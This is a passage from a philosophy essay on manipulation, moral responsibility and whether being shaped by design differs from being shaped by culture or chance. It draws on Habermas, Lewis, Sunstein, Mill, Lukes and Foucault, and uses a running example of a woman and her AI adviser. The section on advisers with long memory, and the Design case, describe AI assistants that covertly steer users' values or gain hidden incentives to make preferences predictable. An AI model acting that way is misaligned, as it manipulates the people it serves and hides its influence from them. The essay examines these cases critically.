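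- *Reliability* concerns changes to the cause while the circumstances stay fixed. The more of these changes allow one to predict the effect, the more reliable the connection. If a champion darts player decides to aim for the bullseye instead of the triple twenty, one can predict where the dart will land. A beginner's decision predicts much less.
- *Stability* concerns changes to the circumstances. A shot to the heart will kill in almost any circumstances, while a shot to the leg may kill only if there is no medical help nearby.

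In Deery and Nahmias's version of Ernie's case, the goddess Diana wants him to steal a wallet. An exciting call from his sister at the crucial moment would distract an ordinary man, but in *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, Torek says Diana would have foreseen the call and arranged for Ernie to turn off his phone earlier in the day. Her decision therefore predicts the theft across more circumstances than his does, which makes her the source of the theft. Torek adds that her control doesn't depend on how Ernie deliberates, because if he had reasoned differently, she could have used other motives to get the same result.

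The table uses invented figures to show how this applies to Mara. It covers ten turns her life might have taken around the time she sold the business, and counts those in which she ends up with each aim. In one turn she falls ill, in another she remarries, and in a third the biology teacher never mentions tidal mud.

| Mara's aim | Culture alone | Correcting adviser, set on the marsh | Correcting adviser, set on the parish hall |
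|---|---|---|---|
| Salt marsh | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Parish hall | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Something else | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The adviser leads Mara to the marsh in nine turns out of ten, while culture does so in four, so the adviser's influence is more stable. The last column concerns reliability. If the adviser had a different target, Mara's aim would change to match, but culture has no single target to change. If the teacher had loved church music instead of mud, Mara might have chosen the parish hall in one or two more turns, but her friends and the films would have influenced her as before.

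The high count doesn't by itself show that anyone is steering. In a village where almost everybody fishes, culture alone might produce a fisherman nine times out of ten. The adviser differs from the village because the adviser could have produced a different outcome nine times out of ten.

Deery and Nahmias, however, also compare the manipulator's decision with the person's own, and Tierney and Glick find a problem with this comparison. A mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday. The boss's decision is the more stable cause of the murder, because the assassin, once hired, would go ahead despite a cold or bad weather, and if she failed, the boss could hire someone else. The assassin's decision is the more reliable cause, because she settles the day and the method. If a source must be both the most stable and the most reliable cause, the murder has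 no source and neither of them is responsible. If being either is enough, both are sources, but so is Ernie, whose decision predicts the theft as reliably as Diana's. The theory was meant to distinguish him from an ordinary thief, and it would no longer do so. Relying on stability alone also has odd results, since the source of a car crash could be a pothole, and the distracted driver who hit it would not be responsible.

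Mara and her correcting adviser are much like the assassin and the boss. The adviser would bring her back from Lisbon, but she decides which creek to open first and whom to hire. Tierney and Glick also consider treating sourcehood as a matter of degree. On that view, the degree to which Mara is a source of the work depends only on how closely her own decisions are connected with it, and the adviser's control doesn't reduce it. This seems the most sensible verdict on responsibility, even though it abandons the contrast between Ernie and the thief. It doesn't answer Garnett's worry, because Mara could be fully responsible for her marsh and still be subject to the adviser's will.

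### The dead manipulator, the bystander and the lucky surgeon

De Marco and Cyr call a manipulator "online" if he monitors his victim after the first intervention, is ready to intervene again, and could succeed fairly reliably. Suppose the psychologists who gave Sally a killer's values die as soon as they have finished. They can no longer correct her, yet she seems no more responsible for the murder than if they had lived.

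A defender of Yaffe could reply that very powerful manipulators do their tracking in advance, by allowing for anything that might divert the victim. A goddess might be able to do this, but Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, argue that even determinism would not make perfect prediction possible in a world with laws of nature like ours. A human manipulator therefore has to stay around or leave behind something that does the correcting, which could be a habit of mind. Garnett imagines a school called Indoctrination High, which instils beliefs as a rigid system that its pupils never examine, so they are unlikely to revise those beliefs as adults, even with no teacher present. Raimondi likewise argues that indoctrination produces a way of reasoning that preserves and reinforces itself.

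If the company behind Mara's adviser fails a week after she starts digging and she can still reconsider, other lives are open to her again, although her aim, the marsh, still came from the adviser. Whether anyone is tracking her affects how confined she is now, but it does not settle whether that aim is her own.

Frankfurt's neuroscientist monitors a man and stands ready to intervene, but never has to. Fewer lives are available to the man as a result, yet he still seems responsible. The obvious repair is to require that the manipulator actually intervene, but a case from De Marco and Cyr challenges the repaired view. Mac is driving to Claudia's house with a machine that can replace her values by radio signal. His truck hits a rumble strip, a coffee cup falls on the button, and the signal happens to reach Claudia, who is asleep on a passing bus. Mac learns what has happened and sees that there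 is nothing left for him to do. Claudia wakes up and kills her neighbour. In a second version, everything is the same except that Mac was on his way to somebody else. The repaired view seems to excuse Claudia only in the first version, but it is hard to believe that her responsibility depends on where Mac was going.

The bystander's case suggests that Mara's choice would be no less her own if the adviser had the power to correct her but didn't use it. If she had decided on the marsh during a walk, while the adviser stood ready to suggest it, she might dislike having had such an adviser, but she would have no reason to doubt her aim.

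Nelida's lucky surgeon raises the opposite problem, because he intervened without being able to track anything. If he had wanted a different result, he would probably have failed. On Deery and Nahmias's account, Nelida's own decision is therefore the source of the killing, so the account gives her no excuse.

These cases suggest that bypassing explains better than tracking why Sally and Nelida are excused. But nobody bypassed Mara's judgment, and for the kind of influence she was under, tracking draws a distinction that intention did not. Diana and the friend who suggests a Snickers to Carl both intend the result, but the friend can do little if Carl declines. Todd, in *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, asks why Diana isn't worried that Ernie will use his freedom in a way she doesn't want, and takes her lack of worry as a sign that he isn't free. Mara's old teacher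 can only hope that she will choose the marsh, while an adviser that wins her back nine times out of ten has much less reason to worry.

Tracking may also account better for unplanned results. Under Waller's conditions, Mara was fully to blame for the flood because the adviser never intended it. Yaffe's proposal instead concerns how she responds to reasons in general. If the adviser spent months making the marsh outweigh everything else for her, it helped produce the impatience that led her to breach the wall. De Marco and Cyr think Yaffe could excuse Sally's unplanned killing of Henry on similar grounds, but not a murder by someone the psychologists had meant to turn into a pie baker.

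### Shame, gossip and law

Culture corrects people too. Parents scold, neighbours gossip, employers pass over the eccentric, and courts fine and imprison. When someone leaves the family religion, people often notice quickly, and many try to bring her back. If a robotic tutor can track a pupil without any intention, a town can presumably do it without a plan. John Stuart Mill thought that such social pressure could leave people less room to escape than the law does. We therefore can't conclude that culture is harmless merely because it lets people stray.

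However, cultural correction usually doesn't push people toward a single aim. If Mara gambled away the money from her business, her friends would worry and her mother would talk to her about it. If she stole, the police would come. But few people would gossip about her for preferring a marsh to an orchard. Most of this pressure keeps people away from certain lives and leaves them to choose among the rest, so it restricts them less than pressure toward one particular life would. In the table, culture would remove some aims from all ten turns and leave Mara's other aims spread out.

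Education can work the same way. Garnett contrasts Indoctrination High with Enlightened College, whose teachers present what they teach as provisional and want their pupils to believe whatever turns out to be true. They presumably correct pupils all the time, for careless reasoning rather than reaching the wrong conclusion. They can't reliably predict what their pupils will end up believing.

Some norms do prescribe a single way of life. In many societies, a woman who didn't want to marry and raise children has faced her family's disapproval, poor wages and unfavourable laws, which all pushed her towards marriage and motherhood. Raimondi hesitates to say that girls in a patriarchal society are indoctrinated, since they tend to absorb its values from language and by imitating other women, without deliberate teaching. But Raimondi finds the resemblance to indoctrination uncanny, and Yaffe's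 proposal helps to explain it. If people would bring a girl back whenever she strayed, fewer lives are available to her, whether or not anybody designed the arrangement. Such a culture may confine her more than an adviser who makes one suggestion and does nothing further to enforce it.

### An adviser with a long memory

To correct someone, an adviser has to notice that she is straying, and one that remembers years of conversation is well placed to do so. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. A set of numbers *V* represents the user's values, and the assistant keeps an estimate of them, *M*. At each step, the assistant updates its estimate:

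new *M* = (1 − λ) × *M* + λ × *V*

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns. Because the user relies on advice that reflects the estimate, her values also move towards it, by α × (*M* − *V*), where α is how strongly the assistant influences her. Her values change for other reasons too, including chance exploration, the people around her and experience of what works in her society.

The assistant's influence alone can reverse most of a change in a person's values if the assistant learns slowly and influences her strongly. Suppose that Mara's values match the assistant's estimate until an illness shifts them by one unit. The estimate then moves towards her new values while her values move back towards the estimate. The two equations imply that they meet at λ / (λ + α) of the shift. If the learning rate λ is 0.1 and the strength of influence α is 0.3 (both figures invented), she keeps only a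 quarter of the change. If the figures are swapped, she keeps three quarters.

An assistant with fifteen years of notes about Mara's hiring and cash flow might keep suggesting projects that suit a businesswoman, just when she had hoped to stop being one. Nobody chose this target for her, since it comes from her own past. Some people would value the steadiness. Tomašev and colleagues consider it a risk when the strength of the influence is fixed, because it can lock in values that no longer suit the person's circumstances. In their model, people use an assistant more the better it matches their values, so they may keep relying on it after those shared values no longer suit the world around them. People in the model are also worse off the further they are from their society's norms, which drift and sometimes change suddenly. Social pressure therefore draws users towards changing norms, while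 the assistant draws them back towards their former selves. The model assumes the assistant's pull rather than measuring it, so its strength in real assistants is unknown.

Tomašev and colleagues also mention a possibility that Krueger and colleagues raised in 2020, that AI agents may acquire a hidden incentive to make their users' preferences more predictable. A system trained on users' responses does better when users like what it offers. This can happen because the system has learned their tastes or because their tastes have become easier to guess, even if no one intended that change. Suppose that Mara accepts six suggestions out of ten while she has half a dozen vague interests, and nine out of ten once she cares only about the marsh. If training rewards the system for her later responses, which its earlier advice helped to shape, it can learn whatever conversational habits tend to make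 users settle down. If training counts only her immediate reply, that incentive is much weaker.

Such a system would track Mara much as the robotic tutor tracks a pupil, but with a looser target. A settled devotion to either the parish hall or the marsh would meet that target equally well, so an engineer who searched the system for a plan for Mara's life would find none. A better test would be whether people who use the system change their minds less often than similar people who don't.

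## Shaping by design compared with shaping by accident

If Mara's adviser stopped correcting her tomorrow, it would still have designed part of her. Some philosophers think it is worse to have been designed than to have turned out the same way by chance, even if nobody interferes afterwards. Others think design is better, because something was bound to shape her and a well-meaning designer is more likely than chance to do it well. Philosophers developed the first argument mainly in the debate about choosing children's genes, while the second comes from psychology and public policy.

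### The grown and the made

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas considers parents who could choose genes that give their child a talent for mathematics, for example. He accepts genetic treatment that prevents a grave disease, because we can assume the child would have agreed to it. He objects to enhancement, where parents pick traits to suit their own preferences, as in what Robert Nozick called a "genetic supermarket". One can set out his argument in six steps.

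1. A person leads her own life only if she can take over, revise or reject what formed her.
2. Whatever she got by chance expresses nobody's intention, so she can do as she likes with it without following or defying anyone's plan.
3. Her upbringing does express other people's intentions. But those people talked to her and expected things of her, and she can dispute what they said and expected, even if only years later.
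4. A trait that someone chose for her before birth expresses an intention that she can neither dispute nor undo.
5. She can never do the same to the person who chose it.
6. So, however useful the trait is, she may be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life or as her designer's equal.

Step 2 relies on a distinction between what has grown and what someone has made. Farmers, doctors and traditional breeders have to work with organisms that regulate themselves, whereas an engineer imposes a shape on passive material. Designing a future person's genes means treating her as an engineer treats material, and when she learns of it, she may begin to see her own body as a product. The change Habermas fears would take place in her mind, so he doesn't need to assume that genes fix anyone's character. He admits that some people might not be troubled by learning that they were designed.

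Habermas argues that freedom depends on chance because someone whom society had formed completely would have nothing of her own to set against its influence. She needs a starting point outside society, and he thinks her birth provides one as long as no other person arranged what she would be like. He draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who saw every birth as the arrival of someone able to begin something new.

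Steps 3 and 4 explain what he means by an "undivided author". Suppose the parents choose musical talent. If their daughter loves music, she can adopt their intention as many children take up a family trade, and Habermas sees no loss in that. But suppose she would rather be an athlete. If her parents had only nagged her to practise, she could have argued or refused, or worked out in later life why she had gone along with it. She can't argue with a genetic programme, which Habermas calls "mute". He says that the designer becomes a co-author of her life without appearing in it as an opponent.

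Step 5 concerns equality. Habermas thinks people can regard one another as equals only if no one's dependence on another is irreversible in principle. Children depend on their parents, but most of that dependence ends when they grow up. Although they will always owe their parents their existence, this doesn't determine what they are like. A designed person's dependence on the designer is irreversible because the two can never change places.

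Habermas objects to intentions that the person affected cannot answer. He is not quite arguing that intention is worse than accident, since the parents in step 3 have intentions too. He would therefore have little objection to Recruitment, where Mara's mother, her friend and her old teacher all make their case to her in person.

### Parents who already shape their children

In *Liberal Eugenics and Human Nature*, Fenton (2006) rejects the distinction between the natural and the manufactured. If everything people do is artificial, then so are cooking and bringing up children. An unassisted pregnancy clearly differs from splicing a genome together, but many cases fall in between, and no point between them marks a moral difference by itself. This objection is even stronger for aims than for bodies, because nobody's aims develop on their own. Mara's interest in tidal mud came partly from a teacher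 who had presumably planned his lesson.

Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, replies that Habermas never treats nature as valuable in itself and expressly declines to make it sacred. Habermas values the element of chance in conception because he thinks people need it to see themselves as free and equal. This answers Fenton, since one can care who chose a trait without caring whether it is natural. But Habermas must still show that people need an origin that nobody chose.

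Pugh (2015), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, doubts that they do. Curing a disease before birth also replaces chance with choice, yet Habermas permits it. Habermas could answer that a cure doesn't impose any particular idea of how to live. But health is a value too, and some deaf parents don't regard deafness as an affliction. A mother's diet also affects her child before birth, as may music she plays during pregnancy, and nobody thinks these prevent the child from leading her own life. Pugh suggests that people come to define who they are once they can critically assess their values, whatever happened before they were born. If so, Mara needs to be able to assess what her influences have left her with, but she doesn't need a part of herself that nobody has influenced.

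Pugh finds it harder to dismiss another part of the argument, that a child may feel bound by the expectations her parents had when they chose her genes. Parents could reduce this risk by choosing only traits that help in almost any life, such as a good memory. Habermas doubts that parents can know which traits will help, since people who can't forget may suffer for it and even a mild physical handicap could turn out to be an advantage. Pugh replies that parents who read bedtime stories can't be certain the stories won't make their child deeply melancholy, but they have good reason to expect the stories to help.

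Later technology may also let children reverse their parents' choices. But Pugh concedes that a child might have to wait years before anyone accepted her consent, and might not dare to tell parents who had paid a great deal for the enhancement. So a child stuck with a plan she rejects remains a serious problem for defenders of enhancement. Pugh thinks that, for some traits, such cases may be too unlikely to justify forbidding every enhancement.

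The most common objection is that parents already shape their children without asking them. Fenton points out that parents have a great deal of control over how a child develops and what she can do later. Human rights give people equal standing despite such inequalities. A genetically modified person who could still reject the way things are could also address her makers as equals. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy asked Habermas why it should matter to someone whether her genes came from chance and her parents' choice of partner or from a designer's preferences. He answered that he was concerned with how she would regard herself, and wasn't predicting that other people would look down on her.

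Vetlesen (2005), in a review of *The Future of Human Nature*, defends the contrast between genetic design and upbringing by arguing that children, unlike embryos, can resist and subvert their parents' attempts to shape them and help decide how they turn out. A child whose parents want a violinist may take up the drums instead, and some parents come to like drumming.

However, some parents leave very little room for this. Habermas discusses children whose parents drill them to become tennis champions or soloists, starting at an age when they can't yet accept or refuse. He grants that such training may be as irreversible as a genetic choice and may direct a child's life just as specifically. He concludes that the training deserves the same criticism, not that genetic design is acceptable. This is consistent, but it weakens his contrast between genes and upbringing. If drilling can also leave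 a child unable to answer her parents' plans for her, then what matters is whether she can answer, and whether they used genes or training is only a rough guide to that.

Wienmeister finds a related difficulty. If Habermas doesn't believe that genes determine character, he needs another reason to think that genetic choices irreversibly affect how people see themselves but upbringing doesn't, and at present any such reason would be speculative. If he gives up the contrast instead, he has no conclusive argument against a community that decides to treat enhancement as part of a good life and can expect its future members to agree.

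### An adult who can question her adviser

Most of Habermas's argument doesn't apply to Mara. She is fifty, and her adviser changed her mind by talking to her. She could have disagreed at any point, and she can stop digging tomorrow. Habermas says that anyone's knowledge of what is good for another person is fallible, so an adviser may offer it only as a suggestion, to someone the adviser already knows as an individual and who can still say no. An adviser would meet this standard if it told Mara it favoured the marsh, gave its reasons and accepted her answer.

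The adviser in Design may not meet this condition, because she can answer only what she knows about. If it has settled on the marsh without telling her, it may have mentioned every drawback of Lisbon and only the pleasures of the marsh. They talk every day, and she can question what it says about travel or tides, but she can no more question the plan behind those remarks than she could question a gene.

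Habermas considers a similar case, in which nobody tells a young person that someone designed her, so that she never has to struggle with knowing it. He answers that hiding the design merely adds deception to it. Herdova also lists secrecy among the marks of being someone's tool, but Habermas gives a more specific reason to object to it. As long as the adviser hides its plan, Mara can't do the one thing that, in his view, distinguishes upbringing from genetic design.

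It is less clear how far his point about changing places applies. Mara and her old teacher can influence each other. He might set out to recruit her and end up persuaded that his trust should sell half its land. She might talk her mother into skipping an evening at the parish to go to the cinema. Her adviser can revise its recommendation when she objects, but she can't lead it to organise a life around an aim she has picked. Patients can't operate on their surgeons either, and nobody thinks this makes them inferior. But a surgeon and a patient are both people, and they might meet again as neighbours, or as customer and shopkeeper.

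This probably matters little to Mara, who has dealt with other people as an equal for decades. It would matter more to a child who, since the age of three, had learned from a machine what to care about. She would resemble the young soloist and might have had few relationships in which she influenced the other party as much as it influenced her.

### Teachers and conditioners

C. S. Lewis drew the line elsewhere. *The Abolition of Man* (Lewis, 1944) begins with an English textbook whose two authors tell pupils that a tourist who called a waterfall sublime was only talking about his own feelings. Lewis doubts that they meant to teach philosophy and thinks they may have given the matter almost no thought. Even so, he argues, a boy who reads the book will absorb the assumption that judgments of value are unimportant, and ten years later he will take a side in a controversy without knowing that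 there is one. The case is much like Tilt, and Lewis says he is concerned with the book's effect, not with what its authors wanted.

Lewis is more afraid of people who would shape others deliberately and well than of those who do it by accident. Educators have always had plans for shaping children. Plato wanted the state to bring up infants, and John Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no turn for poetry. Most of these plans came to little, and Lewis is grateful to the obstinate mothers, nurses and children who resisted them. But he imagines a future in which a small group of "conditioners" can choose the conscience of everyone who comes after them.

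The conditioners would differ from earlier teachers in more than power. Earlier teachers tried to produce a certain kind of person because they believed in a standard that applied to themselves as well. They passed on what they had received, and Lewis compares them to "old birds teaching young birds to fly". The conditioners would not be subject to any such standard, because they would be deciding which standard people have.

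Lewis then argues that the people doing the shaping would have no reason to decide one way or the other. Suppose they ask whether future people should have a sense of duty. They can't appeal to their own sense of duty, because they are deciding whether to keep such feelings. Nor can they appeal to their ideas of goodness or their wish for the species to survive, since they could produce or remove these too. They are left with whatever impulses they happen to have, which come from heredity, digestion, the weather and the association of ideas. If he is right, everybody's values would still be shaped by accident, though indirectly, because they would depend on the chance impulses of the few people who designed them.

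This threatens the assumption, usual among defenders of design, that a designer brings purpose to something that would otherwise happen at random. But Lewis's argument works only against someone who doubts every value at once. A designer who doubts one value can still rely on the others, as people usually do when they change their minds about a moral question. Lewis would presumably say that such a designer still accepts the common standard and is therefore a teacher. In that case there may never be many conditioners. Mara's adviser isn't one if it chose the marsh for ordinary reasons, such as her interest in mud and the town's trouble with floods.

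Lewis also needs the premise that some judgments of value are objectively true. According to the website Lewisiana, the novelist Ayn Rand complained in the margin of her copy that he equates being human with tradition. This is a little unfair, because Lewis claims to find the same standard in Plato, Hinduism, Confucius and Christianity, and thinks these traditions recognised it rather than invented it. Readers who reject objective value will not be persuaded, but they can still ask whether someone lives by what she teaches.

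Mara's mother passes this test, since she gives most of her own evenings to the parish. The teacher passes it too if he still goes out on the mud. The adviser fails because it will never do the cold, wet work of restoring a marsh. People who live by an aim learn what they have to give up for it, and if the aim is bad, they suffer from it along with the people they persuaded. An adviser can learn some of this from people who have restored marshes, but it gives up nothing itself and doesn't suffer if the aim is bad.

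An influence can pass the test and still do harm. The mothers in Raimondi's patriarchal society brought up their daughters to marry and lived by the same norm themselves, but they still confined the girls. Failing the test isn't always a fault either, since a careers counsellor who has never nursed can give good advice about nursing. So the test is better at identifying a source of knowledge and restraint that an adviser may lack than at showing that the adviser has wronged anyone.

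### The case for doing it on purpose

The opposite argument is shorter.

1. Something will form Mara's aims, whether or not anyone intends it to.
2. Accidental influences are as likely to be bad for her as good.
3. A well-informed and benevolent agent would usually lead her to better aims.
4. So it is better for such an agent to form her aims than to leave them to accident.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour by the environment and its rewards, defended a view like this in *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior* (1956), his published debate with Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred therapy. Skinner argued that people already control one another in private life, education and government, often by methods to which nobody objects. Refusing to use a science of behaviour, he thought, would therefore leave people under the control of whoever or whatever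 controlled them already.

Rogers agreed that the science would bring great power, and asked who would use it, on whom and for what purpose. He argued that a science can show how to reach a goal, but somebody has to choose the goal first, and that choice lies outside the science. He preferred to use psychology to help people direct themselves. As evidence that this was possible, he pointed to therapy in which the therapist doesn't choose the client's goals.

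Skinner thought such a therapist was still in control, because the therapist was ready to step in if, for example, the client decided to murder his boss. Even if the therapist withdrew completely, the client's goals would depend on his early religious and moral training, the folk wisdom of his group and the opinions of people who mattered to him.

A therapist who is ready to step in tracks the client in Yaffe's sense, but only rules out certain goals, as most cultural correction does. Skinner's point about early training is a good reply to anyone who thinks a free choice has no outside causes. Rogers could accept that point and still want the client to be able to question his own training.

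His question about purposes is a problem for step 3, because the adviser can't lead Mara to a better aim without knowing which aims are better for her. It may well know what would help her whatever she decided to do, such as good health, sound finances and a clear idea of her options. Pugh's bedtime stories give this kind of help, since parents can expect literacy to be useful without knowing what the child will want to read. The adviser has much weaker grounds for preferring the marsh to the parish hall. Benevolence is therefore a better reason to equip Mara for a choice than to make it for her.

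A defender of design could say that a designer gives people more choice. Pugh quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that enhancements can open up more ways of life than they close. But Pugh points out that having more options doesn't necessarily make someone free to do what she wants, since she may still be unable to pursue the one she cares about. Bostrom's point also concerns abilities, whereas an adviser that leads Mara to one aim gives her a direction. This may well be valuable to her, since she would otherwise spend two years undecided. But if several aims would suit her equally well, the adviser could save her almost as much time by asking which she would like to try first.

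### Defaults and old cities

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein puts step 1 in more practical terms in *The Ethics of Influence* (2016). He calls the setting in which people choose a "choice architecture". A nudge is a feature of that setting that changes what people do without taking away any of their options. Koralus's *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) quotes Sunstein's claim that choice architecture and nudges are both inevitable, so there is no point in wishing them away.

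Pension forms are the standard example. An employer can enrol everyone who doesn't opt out, or only those who opt in. Either way, people who ignore the form get the default the employer chose. The employer could instead make everyone choose, but that forces people to deal with the form, and its wording may still sway them. Similarly, Mara's adviser has to mention one option first. If the order will influence her anyway, the adviser might as well start with the best one.

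Sunstein rules out nudges with illicit ends, such as keeping a government in power, and says that officials should be transparent and avoid manipulation. An adviser that hid its preference for the marsh would fall short of the standards he sets for officials. He is therefore defending open and well-meant influence, and his argument doesn't support the version of Design in which the adviser hides its plan.

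Koralus first questions how strong these effects are. Psychologists have to work hard to find ways of presenting the same options that greatly change what people choose. One of the best-known effects, people's tendency to overvalue what they already own, weakens as they gain experience of trading. Some researchers have argued that no evidence for nudging remains after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. Many decisions can therefore be presented in several ways that lead to much the same choices, and an adviser that uses one of these isn't steering Mara towards any particular option.

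His main reply is that influence can be unavoidable without anyone planning it. People who live in cities always live with some street pattern, but many old cities got theirs gradually, as people built what they needed where they could. Calling this urban planning would be like calling the uncharted parts of the Amazon rainforest garden architecture and concluding that garden architecture is inevitable. Sunstein is willing to use "choice architecture" this broadly, and counts a steep hill, a gust of wind and a romantic moon among the things that may influence a choice without anyone being responsible. But if the term is that broad, the inevitability of choice architecture gives us no reason to appoint someone to design it.

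Sunstein thinks the distinction between doing something and letting it happen may be incoherent. If it is, he can avoid this conclusion, because leaving an old form alone would be as much a nudge as designing a new one. Koralus answers that a government has to make the distinction unless it is totalitarian, since there are many things a liberal government has no right to stop. This is persuasive about governments, whose authority has limits. It doesn't automatically apply to a private adviser, but a similar argument may. When Mara asked her adviser what to do with her life, she gave it permission to answer, but not to make sure she took the advice.

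Even if planning isn't necessary, it might still give better results. Koralus quotes Sunstein's view that unplanned orders do not, in the end, promote welfare, autonomy or self-government. He replies that science and markets have done a great deal for all three without a central planner, partly because they keep correcting themselves. That is a good answer to a general preference for planning, but it doesn't show that any particular person benefits from being shaped by accident. Unplanned arrangements can also do harm, as in the many old cities that burned down because their houses stood too close together.

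### When an accident becomes a choice

Sunstein's argument is stronger once someone knows what a default does. An employer who has read the research on pensions can no longer treat the old form as an accident. Habermas makes the same observation about genes. Once parents can choose them, even a child whose genes they left to chance can ask why they didn't choose better. Wienmeister cites the philosopher Leon-Philip Schäfer, who argues that the mere availability of the technology could therefore change how all future people see themselves, including those nobody modified.

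Tilt could change in the same way. Once the company's engineers discover that their adviser leans towards outdoor projects, they can keep the leaning, remove it or replace it with another, but they will be choosing knowingly. Even if they ignore it, it will no longer be an accident. Skinner and Sunstein are right about that, and it limits what anyone can defend by saying that nobody planned it.

But the engineers still have a choice about what to intend. If they keep the leaning because they think more people should restore marshes, they have moved from Tilt to something close to Design. If they reduce it because they don't want to settle what their users live for, they intend to change the adviser, but they don't intend Mara to have any particular aim. They can therefore be responsible for an influence on her without having to choose her aims, just as a council that learns of a dangerous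 junction has to decide what to do about it but doesn't have to plan the rest of the city.

The engineers may not be able to remove the leaning completely, since any selection of examples will favour something, but they can tell Mara about it. Habermas objected to intentions that a person cannot answer, and his reason also applies to an unintended leaning, because she can't allow for a bias she has never heard of. The engineers have to be specific, however. Koralus imagines a general warning that an AI system "may contain nudges in the public interest", and expects it to be about as useful as the cookie notices on websites. If Mara learns that her adviser recommends outdoor work more often than people's circumstances seem to justify, she can ask it to make the best case for the parish hall.

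## How impersonal and how plural culture is

A company can tell Mara which way its adviser leans, but nobody can give her a similar warning about the culture she grew up in, because nobody is in charge of it. People who reject the comparison between culture and a designing agent count this lack of control in culture's favour, along with the variety and conflict among its influences. These are claims about how societies work, and they are truer of some societies and some people's lives than of others.

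### Mill on custom and variety

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains arguments for both sides. Against the defenders of culture, Mill argues that a society can tyrannise over its members even when no single person rules as a tyrant. The penalties of public opinion are usually milder than those of the law, but they leave "fewer means of escape" and reach much further into the details of life. People can't vote out the prevailing opinion about how a decent person lives the way they can vote out a government.

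Mill thinks people seldom notice this power. Hardly any two countries have agreed on the rules of conduct, yet people in each country find their own rules self-evident and don't expect anyone to give reasons for them. They often mistake a widely shared preference for a standard. The resulting morality can favour one group even though nobody drew it up. Where one class is dominant, Mill says, much of the country's morality comes from that class's interests and its sense of superiority, and he gives the relations between men and women as one example.

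According to Mill, people eventually ask what others of their station usually do, and it doesn't occur to them to want anything else. A man who leaves it to "the world, or his own portion of it" to decide how he lives needs only an ape's ability to imitate. Mill objects to people failing to choose for themselves, whoever influences them. By this standard, Mara would do worse if she had taken up the marsh only because everyone in town was doing it than if she had weighed her adviser's case and found it convincing.

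But Mill also gives the best-known argument for a culture with many sources. He argues that people differ at least as much in character as in the shape of their feet, and that boots only fit if they are made to measure or chosen from a large stock. A varied society gives people a similar choice of ways to live. Mill credits Europe's progress entirely to this variety, since its classes and nations took many different paths, each leading to something valuable.

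Mill thinks the Europeans on each path would have been delighted to force everyone else onto it, but their attempts rarely had lasting success. The variety he admires is therefore closer to Recruitment than to Drift. Many people were deliberately trying to shape one another, and individuality survived because none of them won. If Mill is right, a culture can leave room for individuality without being impersonal.

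He also thought this variety was disappearing without anyone having planned it. People in different trades and neighbourhoods had once lived in almost different worlds, but now they read the same things, went to the same places and hoped for the same things. He blamed schooling, better transport, commerce and the growing authority of public opinion. He didn't take constant change as evidence of variety, because people could change their fashions twice a year and still all change together. He feared that unorganised public opinion would make Europeans alike, as he believed organised schooling and government had made the Chinese. His picture of a China that had stood still for thousands of years is a Victorian caricature, but unplanned pressure may still make people as uniform as a plan would.

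Schools worried Mill because they can be used to apply pressure to conform on purpose. He called a general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". The mould suits whoever dominates the government, whether a monarch, a priesthood or the majority, and the better the schools work, the more complete their power over the mind. He wanted the state to require every child to get an education and to pay the fees of those whose parents couldn't, but to let parents choose the school. He thought any state schools should be one experiment among many. Public examinations would check what children had learned. On religion and politics, candidates would have to know what people believed and on what grounds, but wouldn't have to agree.

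Mill therefore objects when a government both runs most of the schools and decides what their pupils should conclude about disputed questions, but not when it merely intends children to be educated.

### Power without a planner

Political scientists used to look for power mainly where people openly disagreed, and to attribute it to whoever got their way. Critics pointed out that powerful people can also keep an issue off the agenda. Steven Lukes, in *Power* (1974), argues that both sides overlooked the most effective kind of power, which prevents disagreement by shaping what people want. He asks whether it isn't "the supreme exercise of power" to give others the desires one wants them to have. Ordinary control over information, the mass media and upbringing can be enough to do this.

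Lukes says that the bias of a social system can persist in ways that nobody consciously chose. He discusses Matthew Crenson's research on Gary, Indiana, where US Steel helped to keep air pollution out of local politics, largely by doing nothing. Crenson also compared interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that air pollution tended not to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power. The silence of people in Gary was therefore poor evidence that they were content with their air.

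Lukes does set a limit. When we say that someone exercised power, we assume that they could have acted differently and could have found out what their conduct would do. A company that markets a dangerous drug exercises power over the public even if its scientists don't know about the danger, because they could have found out. Cigarette companies did not exercise that kind of power before anyone suspected that smoking might be harmful. "Nobody could have known" is therefore a much stronger defence than "nobody planned it". The company in Tilt can use the stronger defence only while it has no practical way to discover its adviser's leaning.

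In Lukes's account, A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. If the marsh suits Mara, neither an adviser nor a culture that led her to it exercised power over her by this definition. Anyone who objects to domination, meaning another's unchecked power even when it goes unused, will find the definition too narrow. Lukes must also say what someone's interests are when she has no complaint. Gary is an easy case, because few people would choose to breathe poison. It is much harder to say whether a contented wife in a patriarchal town would have preferred another life.

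Lukes looks for the answer in what people do when the pressure eases or a way out appears. Lower castes in India frequently seized opportunities to rise, although outsiders often thought the caste system rested on consensus. Many people then called Untouchables converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which offered them equality. Lukes admits that such evidence can't be conclusive. Converts had also encountered a new influence, so their conversion doesn't show exactly what they would have wanted without any influence.

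Michel Foucault, in *The History of Sexuality* (1976), held that power can have aims that no individual chose. People pursue local tactics, often openly. These tactics support and spread one another until they form a system with a clear logic and discernible aims, though often no one invented it. Suppose a factory owner pays women less because he expects them to leave when they marry. Parents see the wages and spend their savings on training their sons. With little hope of a decent income, the daughters marry early, and the owner concludes that he was right. Everyone involved could give a reason for what they did, but nobody set out to steer women towards marriage.

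It is odd to say that such a system has an aim, since nobody in it holds that aim. If anything justifies the word, it is the system's tendency to restore its result. For example, if one daughter trains as an engineer and still can't find an employer who will pay her properly, her younger sister may not train as one. The system's tendency to restore its result makes it similar to Yaffe's robotic tutor.

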